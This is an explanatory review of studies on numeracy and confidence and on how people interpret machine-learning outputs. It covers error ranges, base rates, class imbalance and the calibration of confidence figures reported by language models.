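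About 200 people took part in each of two online experiments. In the first, participants entered the missing digit in one marked cell of each of 18 partly completed Sudoku grids. Sudoku uses digits but requires no arithmetic. The second experiment replaced the digits with the letters A to I. Participants in both experiments also answered six reflection-test questions, which do require arithmetic. They rated their confidence after each answer and later completed the ability half of the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS) and two anxiety scales.

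On average, participants were overconfident by about 12 points on the digit puzzles, 18 on the letter puzzles, and 22 or 23 on the reflection questions. Three of the 18 grids had no solution, and warning half the participants about this did not make them less overconfident.

People with higher self-ratings were more confident on every task, including the letter puzzles, but they weren't significantly more overconfident on any of them once the analysis held anxiety and gender constant. They also got more of the digit puzzles and reflection questions right. On the reflection questions in the first experiment, the simple correlation between self-ratings and overconfidence was slightly negative (−0.18).

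The letter puzzles are the least certain case. According to the published coefficients, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated ability were about 3 points more confident on these puzzles but solved only about 1 percentage point more of them. The difference, about 2 points of extra overconfidence, is too small to detect with 200 people. Believing they are good with numbers may therefore make people slightly overconfident on unrelated tasks.

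On the tasks with numbers, people with more maths anxiety were less confident than others but also more overconfident. They knew they were doing worse than other people but underestimated how much worse. On the reflection questions in the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in anxiety went with about 10 percentage points fewer right answers, but only about 4 or 5 points less confidence.

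These results call for some caution because anxiety and the other measures together explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in overconfidence. The experiments also included no separate numeracy test, so low skill may have made people both more anxious and more often wrong. Overconfidence scores on the reflection questions depended far more on how many questions people got wrong (a correlation of −0.80 with success) than on how confident they were (0.14). To test whether confidence itself does harm, researchers need to compare people with the same skill but different levels of confidence.

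### Financial and medical outcomes

Peters and colleagues made this comparison in two studies. They predicted an interaction between skill and confidence, in which confidence would help people who are good with numbers and harm people who are not.

The first study used the American panel of 4,572 adults. Participants reported on 13 good financial outcomes, such as having investments, having no credit card debt and never having taken out a payday loan. Each person's score was the percentage they had of the outcomes that could apply to them. An eight-question test measured skill, and the ability half of the SNS measured confidence. The analysis held constant financial knowledge, income, education and other characteristics.

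The second study involved 91 patients in Ohio with lupus, an autoimmune disease that can damage several organs. Doctors used symptoms and laboratory results to score how active each patient's disease was. A score of 6 or more meant the patient might need further treatment.

The table shows what the statistical models predict for people with the lowest and highest possible skill scores. "Higher" and "lower" confidence mean one standard deviation above and below the average. In the financial study, these were self-ratings of 5.15 and 2.41 out of 6.

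| Skill | Confidence | Good financial outcomes | Chance of high disease activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Higher | 82.2% | 7% |
| Highest | Lower | 77.6% | 31% |
| Lowest | Higher | 77.6% | 44% |
| Lowest | Lower | 80.0% | 21% |

In both studies, greater skill was associated with better outcomes only among confident people. In the financial study, people with higher confidence scored 0.57 points higher on the outcome measure for each extra right answer on the skill test (p = 0.002). People with lower confidence scored 0.30 points lower per extra right answer, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), so there is little reason to think that skill harms people who lack confidence.

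In each study, greater confidence predicted worse outcomes for people who got fewer than about three questions right and better outcomes for those who got more. About half of the American panel got at least four right, so greater confidence predicted better outcomes for them.

Peters and colleagues also report that people with low skill and high confidence thought their finances were about as good as skilled, confident people thought theirs were, but their actual outcomes were worse. People who misjudge their finances this way have little reason to ask for help.

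### Persistence as an explanation

Peters and colleagues propose that confidence makes people persist with numerical tasks, and skill determines whether persisting helps them. Suppose a doctor tells a lupus patient who takes 20 mg of a steroid each day to cut the dose by a quarter every two weeks. A confident, skilled patient works out each new dose and is taking about 6.3 mg after four cuts. A confident patient with poor skills also does the sums herself, but takes off 5 mg each time because a quarter of the first dose was 5 mg. After four cuts, she is taking nothing and doesn't know she has made a mistake.

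A patient with little confidence may not attempt the calculation. She might ask a pharmacist, leave it to her husband or put off the change. Her skill then makes little difference. This would explain why skill had no clear benefit for less confident people, and why, among people with low skill, those with low confidence did better than those with high confidence. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers write that less confident people presumably "fail to try".

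In the financial study, skilled people with low confidence were much less likely to make their household's financial decisions than equally skilled people with high confidence, which fits this account. But not making the decisions could instead cause the low confidence, since a woman whose husband has always handled the money may lose confidence through lack of practice.

Confidence may affect more than persistence. *Numeracy and the Motivational Mind*, a 2022 review, also considers people's emotional reactions to numbers and what they conclude when they find numbers difficult. A confident patient who gets stuck on a table of side effects may decide that the table is badly designed, while a less confident one may decide that such tables are beyond her. The ability to deliberate well with numbers is of little use to someone who gives up before starting. The review proposes adding a "motivational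 mind" to dual-process theories, which explain decisions as a combination of quick intuition and slower deliberation.

### How strong is the evidence?

The financial study has a large sample and a clear interaction (p < 0.001), but the differences are small. Among the most skilled, higher confidence was associated with an outcome score 4.6 points higher, or about 0.6 of one outcome out of 13. Among the least skilled, it was associated with a score 2.4 points lower. Peters and colleagues argue that the effect is not small, because a 4.6-point drop is also associated with a $93,905 fall in annual household income. But this comparison also reflects how weakly income predicted the score, since an extra $10,000 a year was associated with only half a point more. Some of the outcomes, such as bankruptcy, are serious enough that even a small change in their frequency would matter. All the outcomes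 were self-reported.

The lupus study has the opposite problem, with large differences but weak statistical evidence. In the analysis that Peters and colleagues had planned, the interaction had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. It fell to 0.037 after they removed control variables that weren't statistically significant. Choosing the controls after seeing the results makes the lower figure less trustworthy.

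The four percentages in the table are also less certain than they look. They are a model's predictions for patients at the ends of the skill scale, not counts of patients. Only 12 of the 91 patients (about 13%) had low skill and high confidence, and even fewer could have had the lowest possible score. The difference in disease activity between more and less confident patients was not statistically significant at the lowest skill score (p = 0.12) or the highest (p = 0.08). In the financial study, the corresponding differences were significant at both ends.

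Neither study can show that mismatched confidence caused the outcomes. Years of debt could make a skilled person doubt her ability, and someone who is overconfident about everything may take financial risks that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure persistence or performance on numerical tasks. A better test would randomly assign people to have their confidence raised or lowered, record how long they worked on a task such as the steroid schedule, and check their answers.

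The interaction seems to have no published replication. FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhu and Feldman tried in 2022 to repeat a set of 2006 experiments on numerical skill and decision-making, with mixed results. Those experiments dealt with laboratory judgements, not with people's health or finances.

A Polish study of 581 people partly supports the idea that confidence can be harmful. Participants reported whether they had experienced bad outcomes ranging from buying clothes they never wore to declaring bankruptcy. People with higher self-ratings on the SNS reported more of them, after accounting for tested numeracy, intelligence and cognitive reflection. This fits the finding that confidence without skill leads to trouble, but not the finding that confidence helps skilled people, who should have pulled the average the other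 way. The full SNS also measures preference for numbers, so this result is not strictly comparable with those findings.

The interaction is a plausible hypothesis, with fairly good support in one domain and suggestive support in another. It would have practical consequences if it were causal. Peters and colleagues warn that raising the confidence of people with poor skills could harm them, and suggest arithmetic practice with feedback for that group. They also suggest giving patients a calendar that shows how many pills to take each day. This should help anyone with poor skills, and it doesn't require assessing the patient's confidence first.

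Neither study involved advice from a model, and the persistence account doesn't clearly predict reliance. In the earlier example, a model gives a patient a 12% risk of heart disease. If she is confident but unskilled, she might insist on working out the risk herself and reject a good prediction. She might equally study the model's figures carefully, misread them and act on the misreading.

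## Does feeling that one understands a model reflect skill or confidence?

A patient who misreads a model's figures may still feel that she has understood them. This self-assessed understanding might come from real skill with numbers, from confidence in her own ability, or from neither. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) addresses the question directly by measuring skill, self-confidence and self-assessed understanding in the same people, though the study is early and very small.

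### Verbatim and gist representations

Gleaves and colleagues took their hypotheses from fuzzy-trace theory, the theory of memory and reasoning behind Reyna and Brainerd's work on numeracy. The theory holds that people who see a number store it in several forms at once. The verbatim representation is the exact number, while gist representations capture its meaning more or less precisely.

For example, a model may have an F1 score of 0.66. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, with recall (R), the share of actual positives that the model finds:

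F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The verbatim representation is just "0.66". The simplest gist is a category, such as "predictive" or "not predictive". A more precise gist is a ranking, such as "this model is better than the last one".

Readers need background knowledge to get from the number to the gist. Suppose a model that looks for a disease has an F1 score of 0.66. If half the patients have the disease, labelling every patient as ill would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.67, so 0.66 is unimpressive. If only 1% of the patients have it, labelling everyone as ill would score about 0.02, and 0.66 would be impressive. Gleaves and colleagues add that the reader needs to know how hard the task has been for earlier models and how much harm each kind of error does.

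Reyna and Brainerd argue that people's decisions depend more on these mental representations than on the numbers themselves. A fall in cancer risk from 5% to 4% is as large as a fall from 1% to 0%, but only the second changes the gist from "low risk" to "no risk". They also warn against taking numbers too literally. For example, a literal reader will favor a hypothesis supported by 70 studies over one supported by 30 much better studies.

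Gleaves and colleagues applied the theory to a user's understanding of what a model's output means, which they call interpretability, and of how the model produced it, which they call explainability. A patient understands what a 12% risk of heart disease means if she knows that it is high for her age and that tablets would lower it. She understands how the model produced it if she knows that the model raised its estimate because of her blood pressure and smoking. A doctor may understand only what the risk means, and the programmer who built the model may understand only how it was produced.

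Gleaves and colleagues predicted that users would experience the two as distinct, and that people with more data-science expertise, numerical skill and need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) would make better sense of outputs. Skilled people are able to work with precise representations, and people with a high need for cognition are willing to do so.

The theory is a little ambiguous because Gleaves and colleagues associate numerical skill with precise, verbatim processing but conclude that making sense of an output depends on less precise gist. Both could be true if skilled people use the exact figure to reach the right gist. The study didn't measure which representations people used, so it can't test this.

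### The study of automated machine-learning systems

The study took place at a design event where four teams of developers each built a data analysis system. Users could import a dataset, explore it, and choose among automatically built models. Some participants were experts in a subject such as botany, conflict studies or counter-terrorism and worked with data from their own field. Data scientists without such expertise used the botany data.

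Gleaves and colleagues recruited 86 people and first asked them to complete questionnaires about their skills and personality, including the Lipkus and Berlin numeracy tests, the Cognitive Reflection Test, the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS) and one question about data-science expertise. After a practice run, each participant received two of the four systems at random, tried them during a set week, and answered 96 rating questions about each. Forty-three people finished at least one evaluation, and 38 of them had also completed the trait questionnaires. The researchers analysed only each person's first evaluation, so that practice with one system would not affect ratings of the next.

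Gleaves and colleagues ran one factor analysis on the traits and another on the survey answers. The table shows the three factors, or groups of traits, from the first analysis. A loading shows how strongly a measure belongs to a factor, and loadings near 1 or −1 are strong.

| Name of the factor | Measures and loadings |
|---|---|
| Metacognition | Cognitive Reflection Test 0.80, Lipkus test 0.79, Berlin test 0.78 |
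| Self-efficacy | Self-rated data-science expertise 0.99, SNS 0.58 |
| Positivity | Extraversion 0.80, conscientiousness 0.68, need for cognition 0.49, SNS 0.45, agreeableness 0.44, negative emotionality −0.57 |

The name "metacognition" is confusing because Reyna and Brainerd use that word for self-ratings such as the SNS. This factor consists of tests with right and wrong answers, so "skill factor" describes it better. Its correlation with the self-efficacy factor was 0.37, close to the usual correlation between numerical skill and numerical self-confidence.

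The survey answers formed four factors: discovering new things in the data, making sense of the output, explaining how it arose, and making use of the visualisations. The factors for making sense of the output and explaining it correlated at only 0.33, which Gleaves and colleagues took as support for their first prediction.

They then looked for traits that predicted each of the four outcomes. The skill factor predicted how well people said they could make sense of the output (β = 0.53), so people one standard deviation higher in skill rated themselves roughly half a standard deviation higher on this measure. The self-efficacy factor did not appear in the final model for any outcome. Nothing significantly predicted whether people felt able to explain how the output arose.

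At face value, people who felt they understood the output were skilled rather than merely confident. This is slightly surprising, because people who rated their numerical ability highly were also more confident on the letter puzzles, so one might expect them to be more confident about a model's output too.

### Weaknesses of the study

The study does not show that skilled users understood the output correctly. They agreed more with statements such as "I can explain what the system's results mean", but nobody checked whether they could. Skilled users may have read the output correctly, or they may have been quicker to find an explanation that seemed to fit it.

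The sample is also a problem, because participants had volunteered out of interest and experience, and half of those recruited never finished an evaluation. People who found the systems baffling may have been the most likely to give up. With only 38 people, the effect of skill is very uncertain. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 1.00, so skill might make almost no difference or a very large one.

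Gleaves and colleagues chose their final models with stepwise selection, an automatic procedure that adds and removes predictors until the fit stops improving enough. It tends to keep predictors that look good by chance in one sample, and the usual significance tests don't correct for this. Three trait factors and four outcomes make 12 possible relationships. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. In the study's favour, Gleaves and colleagues had predicted the link between skill and making sense of the output.

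They had also predicted that need for cognition would play a role, but the data do not support this. Need for cognition loaded on the positivity factor, not with the skill tests, so the result for the skill factor is not evidence about its role.

The missing effect of self-efficacy is even weaker evidence. In a sample of this size, the procedure drops a predictor with a t-value below about 1.3. If self-efficacy's coefficient had the same standard error as skill's (0.23), the procedure could have dropped a coefficient of nearly 0.3. An estimate that imprecise would be compatible with a true effect as large as 0.53. The study therefore can't show that skill matters more than confidence.

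The self-efficacy factor is also a poor measure of numerical self-confidence. It is nearly identical to a single question about data-science expertise, which has a loading of 0.99, while the SNS loads partly on self-efficacy and partly on positivity. A cleaner test would have entered the ability half of the SNS as a separate predictor.

The distinction between making sense and explaining is plausible, but it rests on a factor analysis of 39 combined survey items from 43 people, far too few for stable results. The most direct item on whether users could explain the reasoning behind the predictions loaded on both factors, and more strongly on making sense (0.64) than on explaining (0.54). The other items in the explaining factor were mostly about whether the system had shown users how it worked. A low explaining score might therefore mean that the system gave users too little information, rather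 than that they failed to understand it, which could be why no personal trait predicted the score.

Of the four systems, Gleaves and colleagues name System A as the strongest predictor of a meaningful interpretation, but their table gives System B a larger coefficient (2.14 compared with 1.95). Both coefficients have standard errors above 0.8, so the data don't show which system is the stronger predictor. The table also lists a coefficient for every system, which leaves no obvious baseline. The published counts assign only 37 of the 38 people to a system, so the baseline may be one person with no recorded system. The study is best read as a reason to run a larger one that also tests whether people's interpretations are right.

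### The illusion of explanatory depth

People think they understand how things work in more depth than they do, a well-established finding that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 and called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain.

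The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures. A person who can't name a capital city usually notices at once, but someone who has used zips all her life may not discover that she can't explain how the teeth lock together until she tries. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

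One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be a request for either. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker probably wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A similar distinction appears in the study of automated systems. A patient who knows what a 12% risk means for her may tell a researcher that she understands the model, even though she doesn't know how it reached 12%.

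Researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices, whereas the Dunning–Kruger effect is about people with low skill. A numerate person may therefore interpret a model's output correctly and still overestimate how well she understands the model.

### Self-assessed and tested understanding of a model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who used explanations of a machine-learning model. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with the model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees.

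The explanations used SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Each explanation started from 32%, the share of loans in the dataset that had gone bad, and showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk. For one loan request, having three or more dependents lowered it by 7 percentage points. An explanation covered only one prediction, so participants had to work out the model's general behaviour for themselves.

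Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the values might interact. The table shows the average ratings.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone |
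|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the model's prediction from five ranges, such as 0–20%, and in the other two they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give an average of about 1.9 right answers (6/5 + 2/3). Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85 and those working alone averaged 2.66, so both groups had learned only a little.

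The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanation, which suggests that most of their confidence didn't come from the explanations. Failing the test did not lower their ratings until they saw their results, after which 67% of them gave a lower rating. Without feedback, they apparently didn't notice that they were getting most of the questions wrong.

The drop at the end is weaker evidence of an illusion than it looks. Anyone who hears that she got three out of eight right has an obvious reason to lower her rating, and no comparison group rated itself repeatedly without being tested. The questions were also demanding. A person might know which facts matter most, which is all that a rating of 4 means, and still not know whether a risk falls just above or below 40%. The moderated group's drop of 0.65 points after writing an explanation is better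 evidence, because those participants had not yet received any feedback. Chromik and colleagues asked about experience with AI and spreadsheets but gave no numeracy test, so their data can't show whether skilled people were less prone to the illusion.

Self-assessed understanding has some value. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation and found that people's ratings of how easy an explanation was matched how well they understood the information it stated, but not the information it left out. People found an explanation easiest when they understood its stated content well but were poor at recognising what it didn't tell them. For example, a borrower who correctly understands that her income raised her predicted risk might wrongly conclude that a higher income would lower it.

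People can also come to understand a model better without feeling that they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a case in which explanations based on a model's inner workings improved tested understanding but did not significantly change self-rated understanding. A developer who relied only on the self-ratings would have discarded a useful explanation.

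Even a user who fully understands an explanation may misunderstand the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which seem coherent and understandable to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. A language model might give a clear reason for calling a claim false when something else in the text determined its answer. A clearer reason may then make the reader more confident in a false account of the model.

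### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

Chromik and colleagues studied people's understanding of one model. Other researchers compared people's ratings of their general knowledge of AI with their test scores and found very little agreement.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. They based the self-ratings and the test on the same framework so that the two would cover similar content. Teachers rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". In one test question, they had to choose which of four tasks suits a high temperature, the chatbot setting that makes answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costume designs for a computer game.

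Teachers' self-ratings formed four factors and their test scores three, and the 12 correlations between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Correcting the highest one for noise in both measures would raise it to no more than about 0.35. Teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI correlated more weakly with the most relevant part of the test, evaluating AI's capabilities (0.10), than with the part on basic concepts (0.17).

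Zhang and colleagues then sorted the teachers into six groups, each made up of teachers with similar patterns of scores. One group of 43 (15%) rated themselves highly but scored poorly, and another of 59 (20%) rated themselves low but had close to average scores. As with numeracy, these results compare how teachers ranked on self-ratings with how they ranked on scores. It is also unclear whether earlier training in AI helps people judge themselves. Zhang and colleagues report overestimation only among teachers who had such training, but later describe it as milder among them than among untrained teachers.

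*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other correlations between self-rated and tested AI literacy: 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The combined estimate was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If it is right, self-ratings barely predict test scores. But all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating scale. The largest, which has 77% of the weight, also reports a p-value that doesn't fit its correlation and sample size. Verí says the result does not establish the correlation in the wider population.

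The low correlation is probably not mainly due to a poor test. The study of 514 people introduced the AICOS, a 51-question test of AI knowledge. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on another AI knowledge test, but only 0.04 with self-ratings. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) interprets self-ratings as a measure of what people think they know, and cites similar results for other kinds of knowledge, including consumer knowledge.

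These correlations are well below the roughly 0.45 found for numeracy. One likely reason is that most adults have years of maths marks to base their self-ratings on, but few have ever had an answer about AI marked. The self-rating and test questions may also differ more in content than they do for numeracy. For example, a teacher who says she is skilled at using AI for daily tasks may be right even if she doesn't know what a model's temperature setting means.

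### What self-reported expertise can stand for

Many user studies ask participants how much they know about machine learning and treat the answer as a measure of expertise. Gleaves and colleagues did this, but acknowledge that their question may have measured self-efficacy more than skill, because it loaded with the SNS and not with the numeracy tests.

Self-reported expertise could instead reflect real experience. The top answer to the expertise question was about extensive coursework and professional experience, which is closer to a fact about someone's career than to an opinion of their ability. Numeracy tests also don't cover data science, so a participant could have ten years of experience with databases and still get the Berlin test's dice questions wrong. The loading shows that self-reported expertise can't replace a numeracy test, but it doesn't show that participants lacked the experience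 they reported.

The distinction matters when researchers use self-reports to rule out skill as an explanation. Suppose a study finds that one group trusts a model more, and the researchers adjust for self-rated expertise. If expertise ratings correlate with skill at 0.37, as the two factors did in the study of automated systems, the adjustment removes only about 14% of the variation in skill (0.37 squared), and the other 86% could still affect trust.

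Self-reports also can't show that experts understand a model better if understanding is self-rated too, because someone who rates her expertise generously will probably rate her understanding generously. Verí describes a study of 83 people in which scores on a test of generative-AI knowledge predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did.

Self-reports are the right way to measure confidence, and they can also measure habits. Verí also reviews a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use, which asks about practices such as verifying an AI's claims. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. People may find it easier to report honestly whether they check sources than to judge how well they understand a model.

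To find out whether the feeling of understanding reflects skill or confidence, researchers would need to give the same people a numeracy test and the ability half of the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS), which measures confidence. They would then need to let these people use a model, ask how well they understood it, and test their understanding. If confident people rated their understanding higher than less confident people with the same numeracy and understanding scores, confidence would be inflating the ratings. If skilled people gave higher ratings only because they understood more, the ratings would be a fair guide to understanding.

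## What numerical skill does it take to read a model's output?

A test of whether someone understands a model should cover the numbers in its output. Users commonly meet four kinds: a predicted value with an error range, the probability of a category, an overall accuracy figure, and a language model's confidence in its own answer. Most of the arithmetic is no harder than that in the Lipkus numeracy test, and the usual difficulty is knowing what a percentage is a percentage of.

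### Error ranges and probabilities

Suppose a model predicts that a house will sell for £300,000, with a 95% range of £260,000 to £340,000. If the model's ranges are accurate, about 95 of every 100 houses will sell for a price within their predicted range. A buyer can easily mistake £300,000 for an exact price, or £260,000 for the lowest possible price.

Even readers who are good with percentages can misread a range if it isn't clearly labelled as describing an average or a single case. The model might estimate that similar houses sell for £300,000 on average, give or take £5,000. If individual prices vary as much as in the first example and follow a bell curve, about 80% of the houses will sell for prices outside that range.

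To use a probability such as the patient's 12% risk of heart disease, a reader needs to know which group of people and what period it covers. Many systems show only the more likely category, so a scan with a 51% chance of disease and one with a 99% chance both get the label "disease". Users may then treat the two results as equally certain.

A reader who does see the probability has to decide what probability is high enough to act on, and that threshold is often not 50%. Suppose that missing a case of disease is nine times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed well. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm of doing nothing is 9p and the expected harm of treating is 1 − p. Treatment is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%. The patient with a 12% risk should then take the tablets, even though she will probably stay well without them. The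 arithmetic is easy, but deciding how much worse one harm is than the other takes a judgement that numeracy tests don't cover.

### Overall accuracy

An accuracy of 85% means that the model was right in 85% of some set of cases, so the reader needs to know which cases. A model can do very well on the examples it was trained on and much worse on new ones, so only its accuracy on new cases is a good guide to how it will perform in use.

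People can take the difference between two accuracy measures into account once someone explains it. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) explained the difference between what they called test accuracy and validation accuracy to 196 people, then asked them to rate two models that recognised handwritten digits. The first model had a test accuracy of 99% and a validation accuracy of 80%, while the second had 95% and 90%. The researchers considered the second model better because very high test accuracy can mean that a model has memorised its data. Participants also rated the second model better on qualities such as reliability and trustworthiness, giving it an average of 2.4, compared with 2.9 for the first, on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

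This doesn't show that participants understood why validation accuracy mattered more. Someone who averaged each model's two figures would have got 89.5% and 92.5% and preferred the same model. Newen and colleagues also didn't measure numeracy. They report that most participants without a background in AI felt uncomfortable with the explanations or the accuracy figures.

### Base rates and false alarms

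Even accuracy on new cases can mislead when a model is used to detect something rare. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 20 of them have. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so it flags 90% of the ill people and clears 90% of the healthy ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

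Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. The model's overall accuracy is 90%, because it correctly classifies 18 ill people and 882 healthy ones. A useless model that cleared everyone would have an accuracy of 98%.

The 90% figure is the share of ill people who get an alarm. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of people with an alarm who are ill, which depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the disease is among the people screened. If 500 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same model would flag 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, and 90% of its alarms would be right.

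Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to this information. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) cites studies in which patients and even doctors confused a test's sensitivity with the chance that a positive result is right, so education alone evidently doesn't prevent the mistake.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss the model because 84% of its alarms are false. A person's chance of being ill is 2% before the model is used, 16% after an alarm and about 0.2% after a clear result. The model is therefore a good way to choose who should have a more accurate test, although its output is a poor basis for starting treatment.

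### Counts and percentages

With percentages, the reader needs a formula to find the share of alarms that are right:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

With counts, the reader only has to calculate 18 / (18 + 98), because whoever prepared the counts has already done the multiplications. The reader can also see that the 98 false alarms greatly outnumber the 18 correct ones. Counting made the poisonous-mushroom problem easier in the same way.

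Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. The counts help only if they all come from the same group of people. Readers of a leaflet might learn that the model flags 90 of every 100 ill people and 10 of every 100 healthy people. Those counts come from two separate groups, so they don't show how few people are ill. Counts can also mislead a reader who ignores the totals, as in the drug-trial question that Ghazal and colleagues used.

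It is less clear whether counts help people with low numerical skill the most. They have the most to gain because they are the least likely to manage the formula. But von Felten and colleagues point out that natural frequencies still leave some mental arithmetic. The reader has to realise that 18 should be divided by 116, not by 20 or 1,000, and a person with very low skill may not realise this. Counts might then help moderately skilled people more than the least skilled.

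A designer can avoid much of this problem by also doing the last step and displaying "about 16 of every 100 people flagged are ill". Another option is an icon array, a grid of small figures with the ill people in a different colour. Von Felten and colleagues cite evidence that icon arrays reduce base-rate neglect and improve judgements of medical risk.

### The class-imbalance experiment

Von Felten and colleagues also ran an experiment on base rates that required no arithmetic. They recruited 46 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom rated their medical and AI expertise as fairly low. Participants read the symptoms of invented patients and decided whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw a model's diagnosis and could change their answer. The instructions described the base rates in words, saying that colds were the most prevalent human disease, influenza was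 common, and dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

Each participant used two models, each for 60 patients. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease. About 90% of the other model's training cases were dengue, an unevenness called class imbalance, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The balanced model was 83% accurate on its training cases and 82% accurate on new ones. The unbalanced model was 95% accurate on its training cases but only 73% accurate on new ones, so a hospital that compared only training accuracy would have chosen the worse model.

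The researchers showed participants 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model to make the two models look equally accurate. The table shows how often participants made the right choice when they initially disagreed with the model.

| Situation and right choice | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, model right: switch | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right, model wrong: keep own answer | 58% | 75% |

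Participants mostly ignored the unbalanced model, which protected them from its mistakes but also made them miss its correct advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's one-sided errors and stopped relying on it.

Another explanation is that some participants were using the base rate sensibly. They had read in the instructions that dengue was very rare, but the set of patients for the unbalanced model seems to have included many dengue cases. Rejecting a diagnosis of dengue because the disease is so rare would have counted as underreliance whenever the invented patient did have dengue. We therefore can't tell from the low figure of 12% whether participants distrusted the model or made good use of the base rate.

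However, participants didn't use the base rates fully. Before seeing advice from the balanced model, they chose influenza about 94 times and dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers think participants neglected the base rate for influenza but showed little neglect for dengue, because they chose dengue less often than a cold. This seems too generous, since the symptoms were not specific to any one disease and someone who took the base rates seriously would hardly ever have chosen dengue.

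Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the unbalanced model raised them by about 58%. Participants also became more likely to choose dengue as they worked through the unbalanced model's patients, even before they saw its advice on each new patient. The researchers conclude that the model's bias and the human bias reinforced each other. They added this analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so it needs repeating in a new sample.

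Participants in the experiment filled in questionnaires on numeracy and graph literacy, but the researchers kept these for a possible follow-up, so the published analysis doesn't show whether numerically skilled people are better at resisting a biased model. Skill may matter less here than in the screening example, because the base rates were given in words and participants only had to realise that a disease's rarity was relevant to the diagnosis.

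### Confidence figures from language models

If a user asks a chatbot how sure it is of an answer, it may reply "90%". A numerate reader will take this to mean that about 90 of every 100 answers with that figure are right. She has interpreted the figure correctly, but it will still mislead her if only 60 of those 100 answers are right. The figure is then poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence doesn't match the accuracy. She can't tell this from the figure alone, however good she is with percentages.

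There is good evidence that the confidence figures a model reports are often a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four language models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to giving it to a user or replied "I don't know".

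Confidence ratings from 0 to 100 barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one (the area under the curve) was between 0.51 and 0.68. The ratings were usually better at predicting whether the model would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right. Kumaran therefore interprets stated confidence as a sign of the model's readiness to stand by its answer. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options did better, at 0.62 to 0.80, but users of many chatbots cannot see those probabilities.

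Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties of a model's confidence figures. If a model gave 60% to every right answer and 59% to every wrong one, its figures would separate them perfectly but be badly calibrated. A model that gave 50% to everything and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

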